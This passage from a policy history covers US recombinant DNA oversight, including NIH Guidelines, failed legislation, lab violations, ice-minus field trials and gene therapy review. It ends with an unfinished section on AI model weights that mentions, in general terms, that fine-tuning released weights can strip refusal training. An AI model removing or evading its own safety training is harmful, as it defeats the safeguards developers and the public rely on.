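Some ways of holding companies to the Guidelines did not require a new law. Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic splicing method, and in June 1976 Stanley Cohen, one of the two named inventors, told a meeting at MIT that the university would require industrial licensees to follow the Guidelines. But Stanford did not receive the patent until December 1980, so for most of this period it had no licenses to withhold. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, proposed that the health department use its existing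 powers over communicable disease, under section 361 of the Public Health Service Act. Peterson reports that Joseph Califano, who became health secretary in 1977, had the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announce that it would approve products made with recombinant DNA only if their makers had followed the Guidelines. This gave drug companies a good reason to comply, but it gave none to companies making industrial chemicals, which do not need FDA approval. Even with a drug, the agency would see the records only after the experiments were over.

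### The Kennedy and Rogers bills

In early 1977 most people in Washington expected Congress to pass a law on recombinant DNA. Environmental Law Reporter (1977) described a near consensus on this and identified the law's scope and strictness as the open questions. Many researchers wanted a federal law. Cambridge, Massachusetts, had suspended recombinant DNA work the previous summer, and other towns were writing their own rules. Scientists who already had to follow NIH rules would lose little if Congress extended those rules to companies, and would gain if it also stopped local governments from adding to them.

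On April 1, 1977, Senator Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts introduced S. 1217, which President Carter's administration had drafted. The text is enclosed with *Letter from Norman J. Latker to Holders of HEW Institutional Patent Agreements* (HEW was the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, NIH's parent department). The bill would have allowed people to make or possess recombinant DNA only in a licensed facility and as part of a registered project. The health secretary would adopt the NIH Guidelines as interim standards within 90 days and then have a year to write permanent ones. Federal inspectors could enter laboratories, and employers could not punish workers who reported violations. The secretary could exempt work that posed no significant risk. A state could keep its own rules if the secretary agreed they were at least as strict.

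Kennedy was dissatisfied with the administration's bill even as he introduced it. He asked whether a commission drawn mostly from outside biomedical research should take part in the decisions, and by July his committee had rewritten the bill around that idea. According to Fields in *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill*, the new version called for an independent commission of 11 members, six of them non-biologists, to set safety standards and license laboratories, with 50 federal inspectors to enforce its decisions. The committee argued in its report that the health department was the wrong regulator because it included NIH, which funded much of the research.

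Paul Rogers of Florida, who chaired the House health subcommittee, had a milder bill, H.R. 7897. It left authority with the health secretary and gave researchers a substantial share of the seats on local safety committees. States and towns could impose stricter rules only when necessary to protect health or the environment.

The bills hardly differed on safety. Burke Zimmerman worked on them for the House. In *The Recombinant DNA Act*, his account of their first year, he writes that nobody in Congress ever proposed safety standards other than the NIH Guidelines. Members disagreed about who would administer the standards and whether a city could set stricter ones.

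### Scientists as lobbyists

The campaign against Kennedy's version came mainly from biologists. Its most visible leader was Harlyn Halvorson of Brandeis University, who had just finished a term as president of the American Society for Microbiology. More than two dozen groups, including the society, geneticists and medical colleges, backed a set of principles for any law. They wanted the health secretary to hold the authority and to be able to change the standards as knowledge grew, and they wanted local committees with plenty of researchers to do most of the work. Fields reports that Halvorson thought the Rogers bill met most of these principles, so the society did not oppose regulation as such.

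Several of the scientists' objections to the Senate bill concerned administration rather than the size of the hazard. They disliked the cost of a new agency, which the Senate report put at more than $3 million in the first year, and they thought fines too severe when the government could revoke a license instead. They feared that the bill's technical definition might bring other kinds of genetics under the law, although Senate staff denied intending this. They also objected to the non-biologists' majority. That objection is harder to assess because the scientists had both the most relevant knowledge and the most to gain from being left alone.

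Halvorson also said that four years of experience had shown that inserting foreign DNA either left a bacterium's ability to cause disease unchanged or reduced it. But biologists had spent part of those four years under a moratorium on two types of experiment, and NIH had then banned the most worrying experiments, so the experience came mostly from work that everyone already considered fairly safe.

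Some of the newest evidence reached Congress before it was published in journals. The letter summarizing the Falmouth workshop on K-12 went to NIH eight days before Kennedy's committee filed its report in July 1977, and months before the workshop papers came out. Cohen circulated the manuscript of his experiment with Chang on natural recombination in September, about two months before publication. Scientists who opposed the bill cited both. Sullivan's *Legislative the Laboratories*, a newspaper report of the time, describes people who had first raised the alarm and now believed the research could go ahead "in absolute safety". Neither finding supported a claim that strong. Legislators had to rely largely on the standing of the scientists who vouched for the findings.

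The findings were also hard to use against the bill because Falmouth dealt with K-12, while S. 1217 covered every organism. Even for K-12, the evidence supported loosening the rules in all laboratories, not leaving companies outside them. The scientists could reply that if the danger was small, it did not justify an expensive new commission. This was a reasonable argument against Kennedy's version, but a weaker one against Rogers's, which created no commission. In late September Kennedy withdrew his support for his own bill, citing the new evidence.

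Cohen was among the most active opponents of legislation. He was also an inventor on Stanford's patent application and an adviser to Cetus, a biotechnology company in Berkeley. Yi writes that Cohen avoided closer commercial ties for fear of losing credibility, and that Stanford's lawyers had said he would not profit personally from the patent. His case shows how hard it had become by 1977 to find an expert on gene splicing without commercial ties.

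Universities lobbied too, mainly over local rules. Chira reports in *Red Tape and DNA* that Harvard and two other universities formed a group called Friends of DNA, sent a monthly newsletter to about 75 institutions, and hired a representative who later registered as a lobbyist. Harvard, which had been through the Cambridge moratorium, wanted a federal law that would override local ones. Its officials said scientists should not have to choose a university based on the local rules. Environmental groups lobbied just as hard for towns to be free to impose stricter rules.

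Drug companies were less conspicuous. The witness list in the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977) includes Irving Johnson, vice president of research at Eli Lilly, who brought the company's general counsel. One of industry's main worries was keeping its work secret. Latker, the health department's patent counsel, warned universities that under S. 1217 the government would hold the plans of every recombinant DNA project in the country before work began, and that the Freedom of Information Act gave such plans only unpredictable protection. Registering a project with regulators might therefore reveal a company's work to its competitors.

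Wright's *Molecular Politics* covers these events in a chapter called "Derailing Legislation" and treats biomedical research as an "affected industry", meaning a business that lobbies against its own regulation. The description fits the lobbying methods, and it fits the universities' motives better than those of someone like Roy Curtiss, who had asked for stricter limits before the evidence on K-12 changed his mind.

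### The insulin plasmid and other violations

While Congress was considering how to control companies, a university laboratory broke the existing rules. Two teams at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), and one at Harvard were racing to clone the insulin gene. In January 1977 the RAC approved a new plasmid, pBR322, pending further data. UCSF scientists had built it, but under the Guidelines nobody could use it until the NIH director had also certified it.

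According to Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, someone telephoned the news from the RAC's meeting in Miami to Boyer's laboratory, which passed it on to Axel Ullrich, a German postdoctoral researcher who had been in the country for six months. Ullrich apparently missed the distinction, took "approved" to mean that he could start, and used pBR322 to clone the rat insulin gene. A colleague, Peter Seeburg, made the same mistake with the rat growth hormone gene. NIH often gave even its formal decisions by telephone, and its recombinant DNA office admitted that it was "desperately understaffed".

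The researchers had mistakenly used the plasmid for about three weeks before they learned, at a laboratory meeting on February 4, that NIH had not certified it. According to Yi, they kept working with the clones until early March and showed that one of them carried the insulin gene. Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on March 19, after his department chair, William Rutter, spoke to NIH's deputy director. He then repeated the work with an older plasmid, which NIH certified on April 18. On May 23 the university announced the first cloning of a mammalian gene at a press conference and did not mention the earlier attempt.

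The journal *Science* made the story public on September 30, six months after a senior NIH official had first heard something of it. The Senate held a hearing in November. NIH and the university both investigated, but neither took further action. The laboratory had lost some weeks of work and its first set of clones.

Nobody was in danger. NIH certified pBR322 that July, and Cook-Deegan notes that it was safer than the plasmid Ullrich used the second time. But the rule required scientists to wait until the evidence of safety was complete, and the later good results do not change what the researchers knew in February. Janet Hopson, a writer who spent three months in Boyer's laboratory, found that among its young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules" (quoted by Yi).

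Other scientists doubted that the second round of work had started from scratch. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that the group's speed had raised questions, because a Harvard team was taking much longer over similar experiments. Yi says the researchers finished the published experiment only three weeks after NIH certified the substitute plasmid. The question came up again in the 1990s, when the university sued Eli Lilly over its insulin patent and Lilly used the breach in its defense. In 1995 a federal judge cast doubt on the findings of both investigations and on statements at the Senate hearing. He held the patent unenforceable partly for this reason, and an appeals court reversed him on that point in 1997.

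Workers in one Harvard laboratory complained to Chira that they could have pursued the same discovery in the spring of 1977 if the Cambridge moratorium had not stopped them. Their position was like that of a firm that delays while its rival goes ahead, although they were competing with another university, mainly for scientific credit.

A second case, at Harvard Medical School, largely concerned paperwork. Charles Thomas had sat on the committee that drafted the Guidelines, and he openly called the hazards imaginary. The Environmental Defense Fund requested NIH's records under the Freedom of Information Act and found no formal agreement covering his experiments. NIH suspended his recombinant DNA grants for five months, whereas the group that had used an uncertified plasmid lost no funding. The investigators concluded that Thomas's laboratory had followed the safety rules throughout, although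 he admitted misleading Harvard's safety committee to hurry its approval of the laboratory.

In 1980, bacteria in the laboratory of Ian Kennedy, a virologist at the University of California, San Diego, were found to carry DNA from Semliki Forest virus. Kennedy did not have permission to clone that virus; his approval was for a related one, Sindbis. He resigned from the university. Cook-Deegan counts only two known violations of the Guidelines and omits this case. His second is an unauthorized attempt at gene therapy in the same year.

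All these cases happened at universities, which may reflect where people looked for violations more than where violations occurred. Each university had a safety committee, files at NIH and rivals who gossiped, and journalists and campaign groups could request the records. Companies did not have to keep such records, and outsiders had no right to see any they did keep.

### Why no bill passed

After the failures of 1977, House staff met in December with officials from the White House and NIH to look for something simpler. Harley Staggers of West Virginia, who chaired the full House committee, joined Rogers in sponsoring the resulting bill, which would apply the containment and experimental sections of the Guidelines to everyone for two years. The health secretary could inspect laboratories, suspend research grants, seek a court injunction or impose a civil fine of $5,000, meant chiefly for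 companies. A commission would study the long-term questions but have no power to regulate. According to Zimmerman, Fredrickson called the bill "the most promising solution yet proposed".

The fine was small even then, and would have been trivial for a company close to marketing a hormone. The power to inspect and the threat of an injunction would have mattered more, since either could have delayed a product.

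Zimmerman blamed the earlier failure partly on scientists who did not understand administrative law and partly on the many procedural amendments that stalled the bills. He correctly expected the next dispute to be over the clause on local rules. When an amendment weakened the clause, Harvard withdrew its support. Staggers then asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a new bill. Congressional staff told Chira that the lobbyist's draft had procedural errors, and Rogers produced an alternative that restored the strong override of local rules. The committee approved that version. In the Senate, Kennedy still wanted to let towns set stricter rules than the federal government, but several influential senators did not. By June 1978, Kennedy was rumored to be losing interest.

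Kennedy and Senator Adlai Stevenson of Illinois then returned to the idea of using section 361 and wrote to Califano about it. The department replied that its lawyers thought using it might exceed his authority. According to Zimmerman, the department was also reluctant because the precedent might lead to the regulation of many other activities. Congress and the executive branch each waited for the other to act, and the session ended that autumn without a floor vote in either chamber. Cook-Deegan counts sixteen bills in all, while the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* puts the number at twelve or more. None became law. In 1980 Stevenson proposed a bill requiring companies only to notify the government of their work, and it also failed.

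The National Library of Medicine attributes the outcome to divisions within Congress, and Peterson adds lobbying by scientists who wanted to keep the subject at NIH. These explanations are compatible. Most members accepted the idea of a law, but the scientists needed only to delay it until the alarm faded. One university lobbyist told Fields that he hoped the bill would "fester awhile".

NIH's revision of the Guidelines also made a law seem less urgent, and some critics suspected that this was deliberate. Jonathan King, a biologist at MIT, told Chira that the NIH director had said he wanted the looser rules approved before any legislation took effect. Bernard Talbot, speaking for NIH, answered that the proposals were a year old and predated the current bills. He was right about the dates, since the RAC had begun its rewriting in January 1977. But NIH did have good reason to finish before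 a law passed, whatever it thought of the evidence. The House bill would have given legal force to the Guidelines as they stood when it passed, and any major change after that would have required a formal regulation with a public comment period.

The revision of December 1978 narrowed the gap somewhat. It required any institution that took NIH money for recombinant DNA work to apply the Guidelines to all such work on its premises, whoever funded it. This addressed a problem that had come up at UCSF, where Boyer's team had not sent NIH the usual agreement for an experiment because Genentech had funded it by contract. Companies' own laboratories still did not have to follow the Guidelines.

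### Genentech, Eli Lilly and the ten-liter limit

Genentech first responded to the Guidelines by designing an experiment that needed less strict containment under the rules. Its scientists would have needed a P4 laboratory to clone the natural human insulin gene, and Boyer did not want to work in one. In February 1977 he arranged for Arthur Riggs and Keiichi Itakura, of the City of Hope hospital near Los Angeles, to build an insulin gene from chemicals. Riggs later said that the recombinant DNA controversy had "actually influenced a change in the plan" (quoted by Yi). The team practiced on somatostatin, a much smaller hormone, and announced its success in December 1977. It had bacteria making human insulin by September 1978, and Eli Lilly then signed a contract with Genentech.

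Yi describes using a synthetic gene as a way around the rules, but it also largely served their purpose. NIH required P4 containment because of what unknown fragments of human DNA might contain, and a synthetic gene has no unknown fragments. The rules had pushed a company toward a cleaner experiment, with which it then won the race. The concern about bacteria that make an active hormone remained, and it grew with the size of the tank.

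Eli Lilly dominated the American insulin market with a product it extracted from the pancreases of pigs and cattle. Bacterial insulin offered Lilly a supply that did not depend on slaughterhouses, but it threatened Lilly's business if a competitor sold it first. To sell bacterial insulin, Lilly would have to grow bacteria by the thousand liters, and the Guidelines set a limit of ten liters.

The limit began at Asilomar, where scientists agreed to put off experiments using ten liters or more of culture if the DNA might make something harmful. Its scope changed twice in the next four years.

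| | What the limit covered | How a scientist could exceed it |
|---|---|---|
| June 1976 | More than ten liters of bacteria with recombinant DNA *known* to make harmful products | RAC approval for work of direct benefit to society, with special precautions |
| December 1978 | More than ten liters of bacteria with *any* recombinant DNA | Rigorous characterization of the DNA showing no harmful sequences, or an exception from the NIH director |

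The 1976 rules allowed a large culture unless it was known to be harmful, but the 1978 revision required the scientist to show that it was not. The revision loosened most of the other rules but tightened this one, just as large cultures were becoming commercially interesting.

Concern about volume was sound, because the EK2 standard, which allowed 10,000 survivors from a spilled liter of dense culture, would allow ten million from a 1,000-liter tank. But ten liters was a round number not based on any measured danger, and the drug industry had decades of experience growing microbes in enormous tanks to make antibiotics.

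Lilly and Genentech asked to exceed the ten-liter limit to make insulin. Their synthetic gene easily met the first part of the 1978 test, which required the DNA to be well characterized, because chemists knew its whole sequence. Deciding whether a gene for an active hormone counted as harmful took more judgment. NIH allowed the larger cultures case by case on the RAC's advice, and in April 1980 it published containment standards for large-scale work that adapted the P1 to P3 levels to industrial equipment. By 1982 companies still had to consult a local safety committee about cultures over ten liters, but that committee could decide what containment they needed.

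NIH had no power to require companies to follow its Guidelines. In January 1980 it added a section on voluntary compliance. A company could submit its projects to the RAC, ask NIH to approve its local safety committee and follow the same procedures as a university, and NIH would try to protect its trade secrets. Companies faced no penalty from NIH for staying out, or for joining and then breaking the rules.

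In his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, LeRoy Walters describes how this changed the RAC. The committee had always worked in public, but now it had to decide whether to close its meetings when members examined information that a company considered proprietary. Fredrickson encouraged the members to take on the role until the FDA and other agencies were ready for it. He was later pleased that the committee had helped to prevent delays between the laboratory and the manufacturing plant. That was a legitimate aim, but not usually one for which a safety committee is praised. The FDA approved Lilly's human insulin in October 1982.

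The exceptions meet only some of the tests for learning. The insulin gene was fully known, the host was K-12, and engineered containment replaced the simple limit on volume. All three facts were relevant to the precaution NIH was relaxing. But the timing followed the companies' production plans, and there had been no new study of what would happen if a large volume of hormone-making bacteria escaped.

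### Competition from abroad

Opponents of strict regulation also warned that it would send research and industry overseas. The insulin race gave them an unusual example. Yi reports that Biogen, the company associated with Walter Gilbert of Harvard, did its cloning in a P4 (maximum-containment) laboratory in Britain. Gilbert's group went there because it could use that laboratory, not to find laxer rules.

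Britain regulated companies more strictly than the United States did. From 1978, British law required every laboratory, public or private, to notify the authorities before doing recombinant DNA work, and the official Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group advised on containment. The government still wanted a biotechnology industry, and in 1980 it helped found a company, Celltech, because it feared that foreign firms would otherwise profit from discoveries made in Britain.

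Foreign competition was a real commercial threat, but it was a much weaker argument against binding American companies, since the main European competitor already bound its own. The argument worked better against high containment levels, because a company that needed P3 in one country and P1 in another would notice the difference. The major countries were lowering their levels at about the same time, so each could cite the others to justify its own reductions.

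### Cambridge

Cambridge regulated recombinant DNA research, which Congress had failed to do. In the summer of 1976 its mayor, Alfred Vellucci, led a campaign to ban the research at Harvard and MIT, and the city council imposed a three-month moratorium, which it later extended by four months. The council also appointed a review board, mostly of ordinary residents. The board spent months hearing from scientists on both sides, then recommended allowing the research under the NIH Guidelines with some additions. The council agreed in February 1977.

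The resulting ordinance applied to anyone working with recombinant DNA in the city, whether or not they had federal funding. According to Peterson, it added containment requirements to NIH's and provided for health monitoring. The Cambridge Biohazards Committee reviewed the work, and Chira reports that city officials had to approve its decisions, an arrangement meant to offset pressure from the universities.

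Harvard's scientists resented the delay, and their complaint about losing ground to UCSF has some substance, because seven months is a long time in a race. But the board, made up of residents with no stake in the research, examined the question without panicking and let the work resume. It did so before Falmouth, without the reassuring evidence on K-12. A White House aide told Chira in 1978 that Cambridge seemed to have found a "liveable compromise" and that the administration would hate to override it.

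In the early 1980s, Biogen wanted to open a laboratory in Cambridge. The council revised the ordinance in 1981 to require a permit for commercial work, rather than exempting companies or trying to keep them out. Biogen moved in, other firms followed, and the area around MIT became one of the densest clusters of biotechnology companies in the world. The companies came for the scientists at Harvard and MIT and would probably have come without an ordinance. Cambridge therefore shows only that a binding rule with inspections and public members did not drive the industry away. The ordinance may even have helped companies, since they could show worried neighbors a permit.

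### How much the gap mattered

Defenders of the voluntary system can say that it worked. Cook-Deegan writes that privately funded scientists generally followed the Guidelines voluntarily, and thinks tighter or less flexible rules would have led to more violations. The National Library of Medicine reports that in three decades of research nobody had accidentally created a new epidemic pathogen, and nobody traced an illness to the companies' recombinant bacteria in this period. The industry was also small, and Genentech and Lilly, the companies with the most to lose from a scandal, brought their plans to the RAC.

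This compliance may not have been entirely voluntary. The National Library of Medicine says that the FDA and other agencies "compelled" the few private laboratories to comply, which fits Peterson's account of Califano's instruction. A drug company that ignored NIH in 1980 risked its product approval, lawsuits if anyone fell ill, and perhaps another bill in Congress. In terms of the race between two firms, several outside penalties already discouraged them from skipping precautions. Drug companies' good behavior under those conditions is weak evidence of how companies behave when they are bound only by a promise.

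The record is also thinner for companies than for universities, because NIH's files cover only the firms that submitted their work. An epidemic would have been hard to miss, so the absence of a known one is evidence that none occurred. The absence of known illness among workers is weaker evidence, because illness could have gone unnoticed where nobody monitored workers' health. Cambridge required such monitoring, but most of the country did not.

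## Rules on outdoor release and human gene transfer

By 1982 NIH had exempted most work with K-12, but two other precautions lasted years longer. These were the 1976 ban on releasing organisms with recombinant DNA outdoors and the RAC's public review, which developed later, of experiments that put genes into people. The evidence that had led NIH to relax the laboratory rules was little help with either. K-12 was reassuring because it survived poorly outside the laboratory, but a bacterium that protects a crop has to survive on the crop, and a gene that treats a patient has to work inside the patient.

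### From a ban to case-by-case permission

The ban was absolute for only two and a half years. In its December 1978 revision, NIH kept the prohibition but let its director waive it for individual experiments. Pendorf (1985), in *Regulating the Environmental Release of Genetically Engineered Organisms*, explains that scientists had become interested in organisms that would do useful work outdoors, which NIH had not anticipated in the 1976 rules. NIH said that any waiver would have to comply with the National Environmental Policy Act, a 1969 law that requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major actions and publish the findings. NIH's impact statement on the Guidelines had not covered outdoor release, because the Guidelines then banned it.

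By 1983 the director had approved three releases. One was of corn with a fuller set of amino acids, and another was of tomato and tobacco plants that would get disease resistance from modified pollen. The third, proposed by Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos of the University of California, Berkeley, was the first to be ready.

Water in a plant can stay liquid a few degrees below freezing unless ice crystals have a surface to form on. Lindow and his colleagues had found that some common leaf bacteria make a protein that provides this surface at temperatures as warm as −1°C. Lindow deleted the gene for the protein. If he sprayed the resulting "ice-minus" bacteria on a field early in the season, they would take up the space and nutrients before the ordinary bacteria arrived, and the crop might survive a light frost. Farmers were losing $1 billion to $3 billion worth of crops to frost each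 year.

Lindow had already shown in outdoor tests that the idea worked, using bacteria that had lost the protein through conventional mutation. NIH's rules did not apply to those bacteria because they contained no recombinant DNA. He wanted to use recombinant bacteria instead because conventional mutants tend to revert and may carry other, unknown changes. The RAC asked him to revise his first proposal, and in 1983 it unanimously backed a version with fewer test plots.

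### What the courts required

In September 1983 the Foundation on Economic Trends and several co-plaintiffs sued to stop the test. Jeremy Rifkin, the foundation's president, wanted to halt all genetic engineering. The opponents took many of their arguments from Lindow's own papers, which suggested that the ordinary bacteria might kill some insect pests in cold weather, help hardy plants freeze gradually, and play a part in forming rain. These effects might change if ice-minus widely displaced the ordinary bacteria. NIH and the university replied that the altered bacteria had failed to outcompete the ordinary ones in laboratory chambers. Pendorf thought the experiment itself was probably harmless, but pointed out that a successful product would not need to outcompete anything, because farmers would spread it across whole regions.

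In May 1984, Judge John Sirica found that NIH had probably broken the environmental law. He blocked Lindow's test and barred NIH from approving any more releases. On appeal, in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), the D.C. Circuit lifted the ban on approvals but kept the block on Lindow's test, because NIH had not shown the "rigorous attention to environmental concerns demanded by law". Neither court required proof that the bacterium was safe, but NIH had to produce an environmental assessment, a short public document with enough evidence to justify either a finding of no significant impact or a full impact statement.

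Fogleman (1987) argues in *Regulating Science* that the appeals court "elevated form over substance". She notes that the RAC had made Lindow revise his plan, that NIH had published the committee's discussion alongside the approval, and that the earlier field trials had in effect been a risk assessment. Her criticism is fair, but those trials, which used chemically mutated bacteria, were a less complete test than she suggests. Lindow preferred the recombinant strain because it was more stable, and a change that does not revert could also last longer in the wild. The court also noted that the engineered bacteria had survived longer than the chemically mutated ones. The main environmental question was how far the bacteria might spread, but none of the RAC members who approved the test was an ecologist. NIH appointed two ecologists after the lawsuit.

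NIH did not take long to complete the required assessment, finishing it in January 1985, a month before the appeals court ruled. If it had finished the assessment in 1983, Rifkin would have had a much weaker case.

The injunction also showed that the Guidelines did not bind private companies. Advanced Genetic Sciences, an Oakland company that sponsored Lindow's research, asked the RAC to approve tests of the same bacterium on other crops, and the committee recommended approval. Sirica had said he could not stop NIH from reviewing such requests because NIH had no authority over private work.

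### The rooftop test and the 1986 framework

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) closed that gap by treating ice-minus as a pesticide. It reasoned that the ordinary bacteria were pests because they helped cause frost damage, so a product that displaced them was a pesticide. An official who had written the FDA's opinion on the test mocked this in The Washington Times (2007), saying that EPA might as well regulate trash cans because litter is an environmental pest. The classification was odd, but it gave a federal agency legal power over a company's field test. EPA normally exempted pesticide trials on less than ten acres, but in 1984 it stopped automatically exempting trials of engineered microbes because they can multiply and spread beyond the plot.

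EPA (1985) announced permits for Advanced Genetic Sciences on November 14. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that the company's share price had doubled within a few weeks on rumors of the decision. News emerged early in 1986 that the company had injected the bacteria into trees on the roof of its headquarters months before it had a permit. Its research director told a House subcommittee that the staff had not considered this a field test because they believed the trees would keep the bacteria from escaping. He conceded that the company should have notified EPA (Los Angeles Times, *EPA Should Have Been Notified of Bacteria Test, Official Admits*). EPA fined the company.

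Nobody reported any harm from the rooftop test, or from the uncertified plasmid in San Francisco eight years earlier. But the company had decided for itself what counted as containment while waiting for a regulator to decide whether release was acceptable. The episode also delayed the company. Officials in Monterey County, the original site, had imposed a moratorium on the planned release, so the company had to find another site and get EPA's approval again.

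The White House's Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, published in June 1986, divided responsibility for the field among five agencies under ten existing laws, mostly according to a product's intended use. EPA took microbial pesticides, and the Department of Agriculture took organisms that might be plant pests. EPA would review the engineered microbes it considered least worrying within 30 days, and those that could cause disease or that combined genes from different genera within 90 days. The Department of Agriculture asked for applications 180 days ahead. NIH kept its rules for the scientists it funded but could defer to the other agencies on outdoor tests.

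Congress had written none of these laws with engineered organisms in mind. Fogleman describes overlaps that let applicants choose the quickest agency, and gaps where no agency clearly had authority. One RAC member called the draft "an enormous can of worms". But the framework did bind companies, which the bills of 1977 and 1978 had failed to do, and it took effect without a vote in Congress.

It also made lawsuits harder to win. Rifkin had earlier beaten an agency that had not written down its reasons. In March 1986 he lost to EPA when a federal court held that its permit complied with the pesticide law, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986). In December the same court dismissed his challenge to the framework, ruling that his foundation had no standing to sue.

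On April 24, 1987, workers sprayed about 2,500 strawberry plants in Contra Costa County, California, with the company's bacteria. Five days later Lindow began his own test on potatoes, ending what *Release Also Frees Scientist*, in The Scientist, called "a five-year journey". The strawberry trial seemed to go well scientifically, but *Modified Rules for Modified Bugs* (Marchant, 1988) reports that delay, opposition and economic trends had endangered the whole project. The company's head of research said the company could not afford to educate every community where it wanted to work.

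The delay changed the oversight much more than it changed the experiment. By 1987 an environmental assessment had been published, ecologists sat on the RAC, and a regulator could fine a company. The courts directly caused only part of the delay. Much of the time after November 1985 was spent on the rooftop investigation, the search for a site and the second approval.

### Putting genes into people

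Human gene transfer means putting recombinant DNA, or genetic material derived from it, into a person. The more familiar term, "gene therapy," implies a benefit that early experiments rarely produced. The RAC became involved largely because of Martin Cline, who led the hematology department at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). In July 1980 he treated two young women with thalassemia, an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. He removed some of their blood cells, exposed the cells to recombinant DNA carrying a working gene, and returned them.

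Cook-Deegan describes how Cline got around his reviewers. UCLA's committee on human experiments had been considering his plan for 14 months, and all four of its outside consultants thought it premature. To avoid a second review by the committee that enforced the recombinant DNA rules, Cline had offered to cut the DNA into fragments so that it would no longer count as recombinant. Cook-Deegan considers this version arguably more dangerous and less likely to work. The Guidelines had pushed Genentech toward a cleaner experiment with its synthetic insulin gene, but they gave Cline a reason to propose a worse one. Cline used the recombinant DNA anyway, after telling the Israeli hospital and both patients that he would not. UCLA's committee rejected his plan the day after he finished treating the second patient.

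The rules still applied to Cline's work abroad because they covered DNA made with federal money and research on people by UCLA staff anywhere. He resigned as department chair, lost several grants, and for three years had to attach NIH's report on his conduct to certain grant applications. The scientists who used the uncertified plasmid had faced no penalty. Cook-Deegan thinks Cline's breach of the recombinant DNA rules would have seemed minor on its own, and that the way he had treated two patients made the case serious.

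In 1984 the RAC set up a working group, chaired by LeRoy Walters, to prepare for proposals for human gene transfer. The group drew up more than a hundred questions for researchers to answer, and the RAC discussed each proposal in public. The RAC said it would not "at present" consider changes that a patient's children could inherit. The first approved treatment came in 1990, when NIH doctors gave modified cells to Ashanthi DeSilva, a four-year-old with an inherited immune deficiency, according to The Clinical Times. By December 1996 the RAC had considered 149 proposals.

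That year NIH's director, Harold Varmus, proposed abolishing the committee because the FDA already reviewed the same trials. After objections, he kept it but cut it from 25 members to 15, mainly to discuss new kinds of experiment in public. There were commercial reasons to want that discussion, since a panel commissioned by Varmus had recently criticized companies for using trials to attract investors (Brown, *Industry Researchers Decry Tone Of NIH Gene Therapy Panel Report*).

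Jesse Gelsinger died in September 1999, aged 18, four days after researchers at the University of Pennsylvania gave him an engineered virus carrying a gene for a liver enzyme. He had a fairly mild form of the enzyme deficiency, which he controlled with diet and drugs, and he had volunteered for a safety trial that was not expected to cure him. The RAC had reviewed and approved the trial years earlier. The FDA found that the researchers had failed to report earlier volunteers' side effects properly, and it halted trials at the university's gene therapy institute. The death led to wider efforts to protect research volunteers, according to Steinbrook. The case also showed the limits of advance review, since much of the relevant evidence appeared only after the trial had begun.

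The RAC's public role still had some value. When 36-year-old Jolee Mohr died during another company's trial in 2007, the committee discussed the case openly. Darnovsky (2007), in *Gene Therapy Death Raises Ethical Issues*, contrasted this openness with the FDA, which had the real authority but did much of its work in private to protect companies' proprietary information.

NIH (2016) narrowed the criteria for public review, on the advice of the Institute of Medicine. Three years later it ended its review of individual trials, citing "duplicative reporting requirements" (NIH 2019). Trials still needed FDA permission to begin, and local committees still reviewed their ethics and biosafety. But NIH no longer registered trials or collected their safety reports, and Young notes that a national database of gene transfer studies also closed. The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee was renamed to advise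 on new technologies in general, and first met under its new name in December 2019. Hammond (2020) complains in *The quiet death of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC)* that few people outside American science noticed the change.

### Why these controls lasted

Outsiders' ability to sue explains part of the history of outdoor release. Rifkin could sue because a federal agency had made a decision and the law entitled the public to see its reasoning. Nobody could have brought such a suit against a company testing ice-minus on its own before EPA stepped in. Such lawsuits also had little to do with the survival of gene transfer review.

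For gene transfer, it mattered more that the possible victims were identifiable people. Cook-Deegan writes that respect for the rules on human subjects runs "strong and deep", whereas the biohazards of recombinant DNA came to look speculative. A scientist who thought the Guidelines were pointless could still see why Cline should not have lied to a patient. The possible victims of outdoor release were not identifiable in the same way, although people living near a test site could see that they might be harmed, as Monterey County's moratorium suggests.

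Legal authority mattered in both cases. EPA and the FDA could stop a company, and their rules did not depend on scientists' continued interest. But the penalties were not always severe. When Gary Strobel, a plant pathologist at Montana State University, injected engineered bacteria into elm trees without permission in 1987 and described it as civil disobedience, the strongest sanction EPA could impose was to bar him for a year from applying for tests without a co-sponsor. NIH had no regulatory powers, yet it had punished Cline much more severely by withdrawing his grants. The FDA's authority preserved the requirement for permission, but it also gave NIH its reason for ending the RAC's review, an older and more public process that now looked redundant.

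A less flattering explanation is that caution and habit kept both controls in place after the evidence no longer supported them. Both applied because an experiment used recombinant DNA, whether or not that made the experiment more dangerous. Lindow could spray a chemically mutated bacterium without asking NIH, but needed years of review for a more precisely altered one. In August 1987, four months after the strawberry test, a National Academy of Sciences panel concluded that recombinant DNA methods posed no "unique hazards" outdoors. The RAC's history also gives this explanation some support, because gene transfer gave the committee a new purpose just as its laboratory work was disappearing.

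I find this argument largely convincing for ice-minus, but weaker for outdoor release as a whole. Marchant reports that critics complained that the academy's five-member panel had only one ecologist, and that a hazard need not be unique to genetic engineering to be serious: kudzu, an ordinary imported vine, overran parts of the American South. One harmless bacterium is poor evidence that the next organism is safe, which is a reason to review releases case by case. EPA had partly accepted the point about method by 1986, when it began to sort microbes by their traits and the source of their genes.

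By 2019 there was a reasonable case for ending the second federal review of gene transfer trials, since the FDA, unlike the RAC, could stop a trial. The case for giving up the RAC's public discussion and shared records was weaker, because the FDA did not fully replace them. NIH has also tightened some of its rules since then, adding requirements for research on organisms with gene drives, genetic elements that can spread through a wild population faster than ordinary inheritance allows (NIH, 2024).

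## Withholding AI model weights, from GPT-2 to 2026

Publishing a model's weights is as hard to reverse as spraying engineered bacteria on a field, because copies on other servers keep working even if the developer deletes the original. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but a user who has the weights can undo much of that with a little more training. The news site Forkast made both points about Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Its 1.4 terabytes of weights would fit on an ordinary hard drive, although running the model takes a rack of expensive chips.

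### Alternatives to full release

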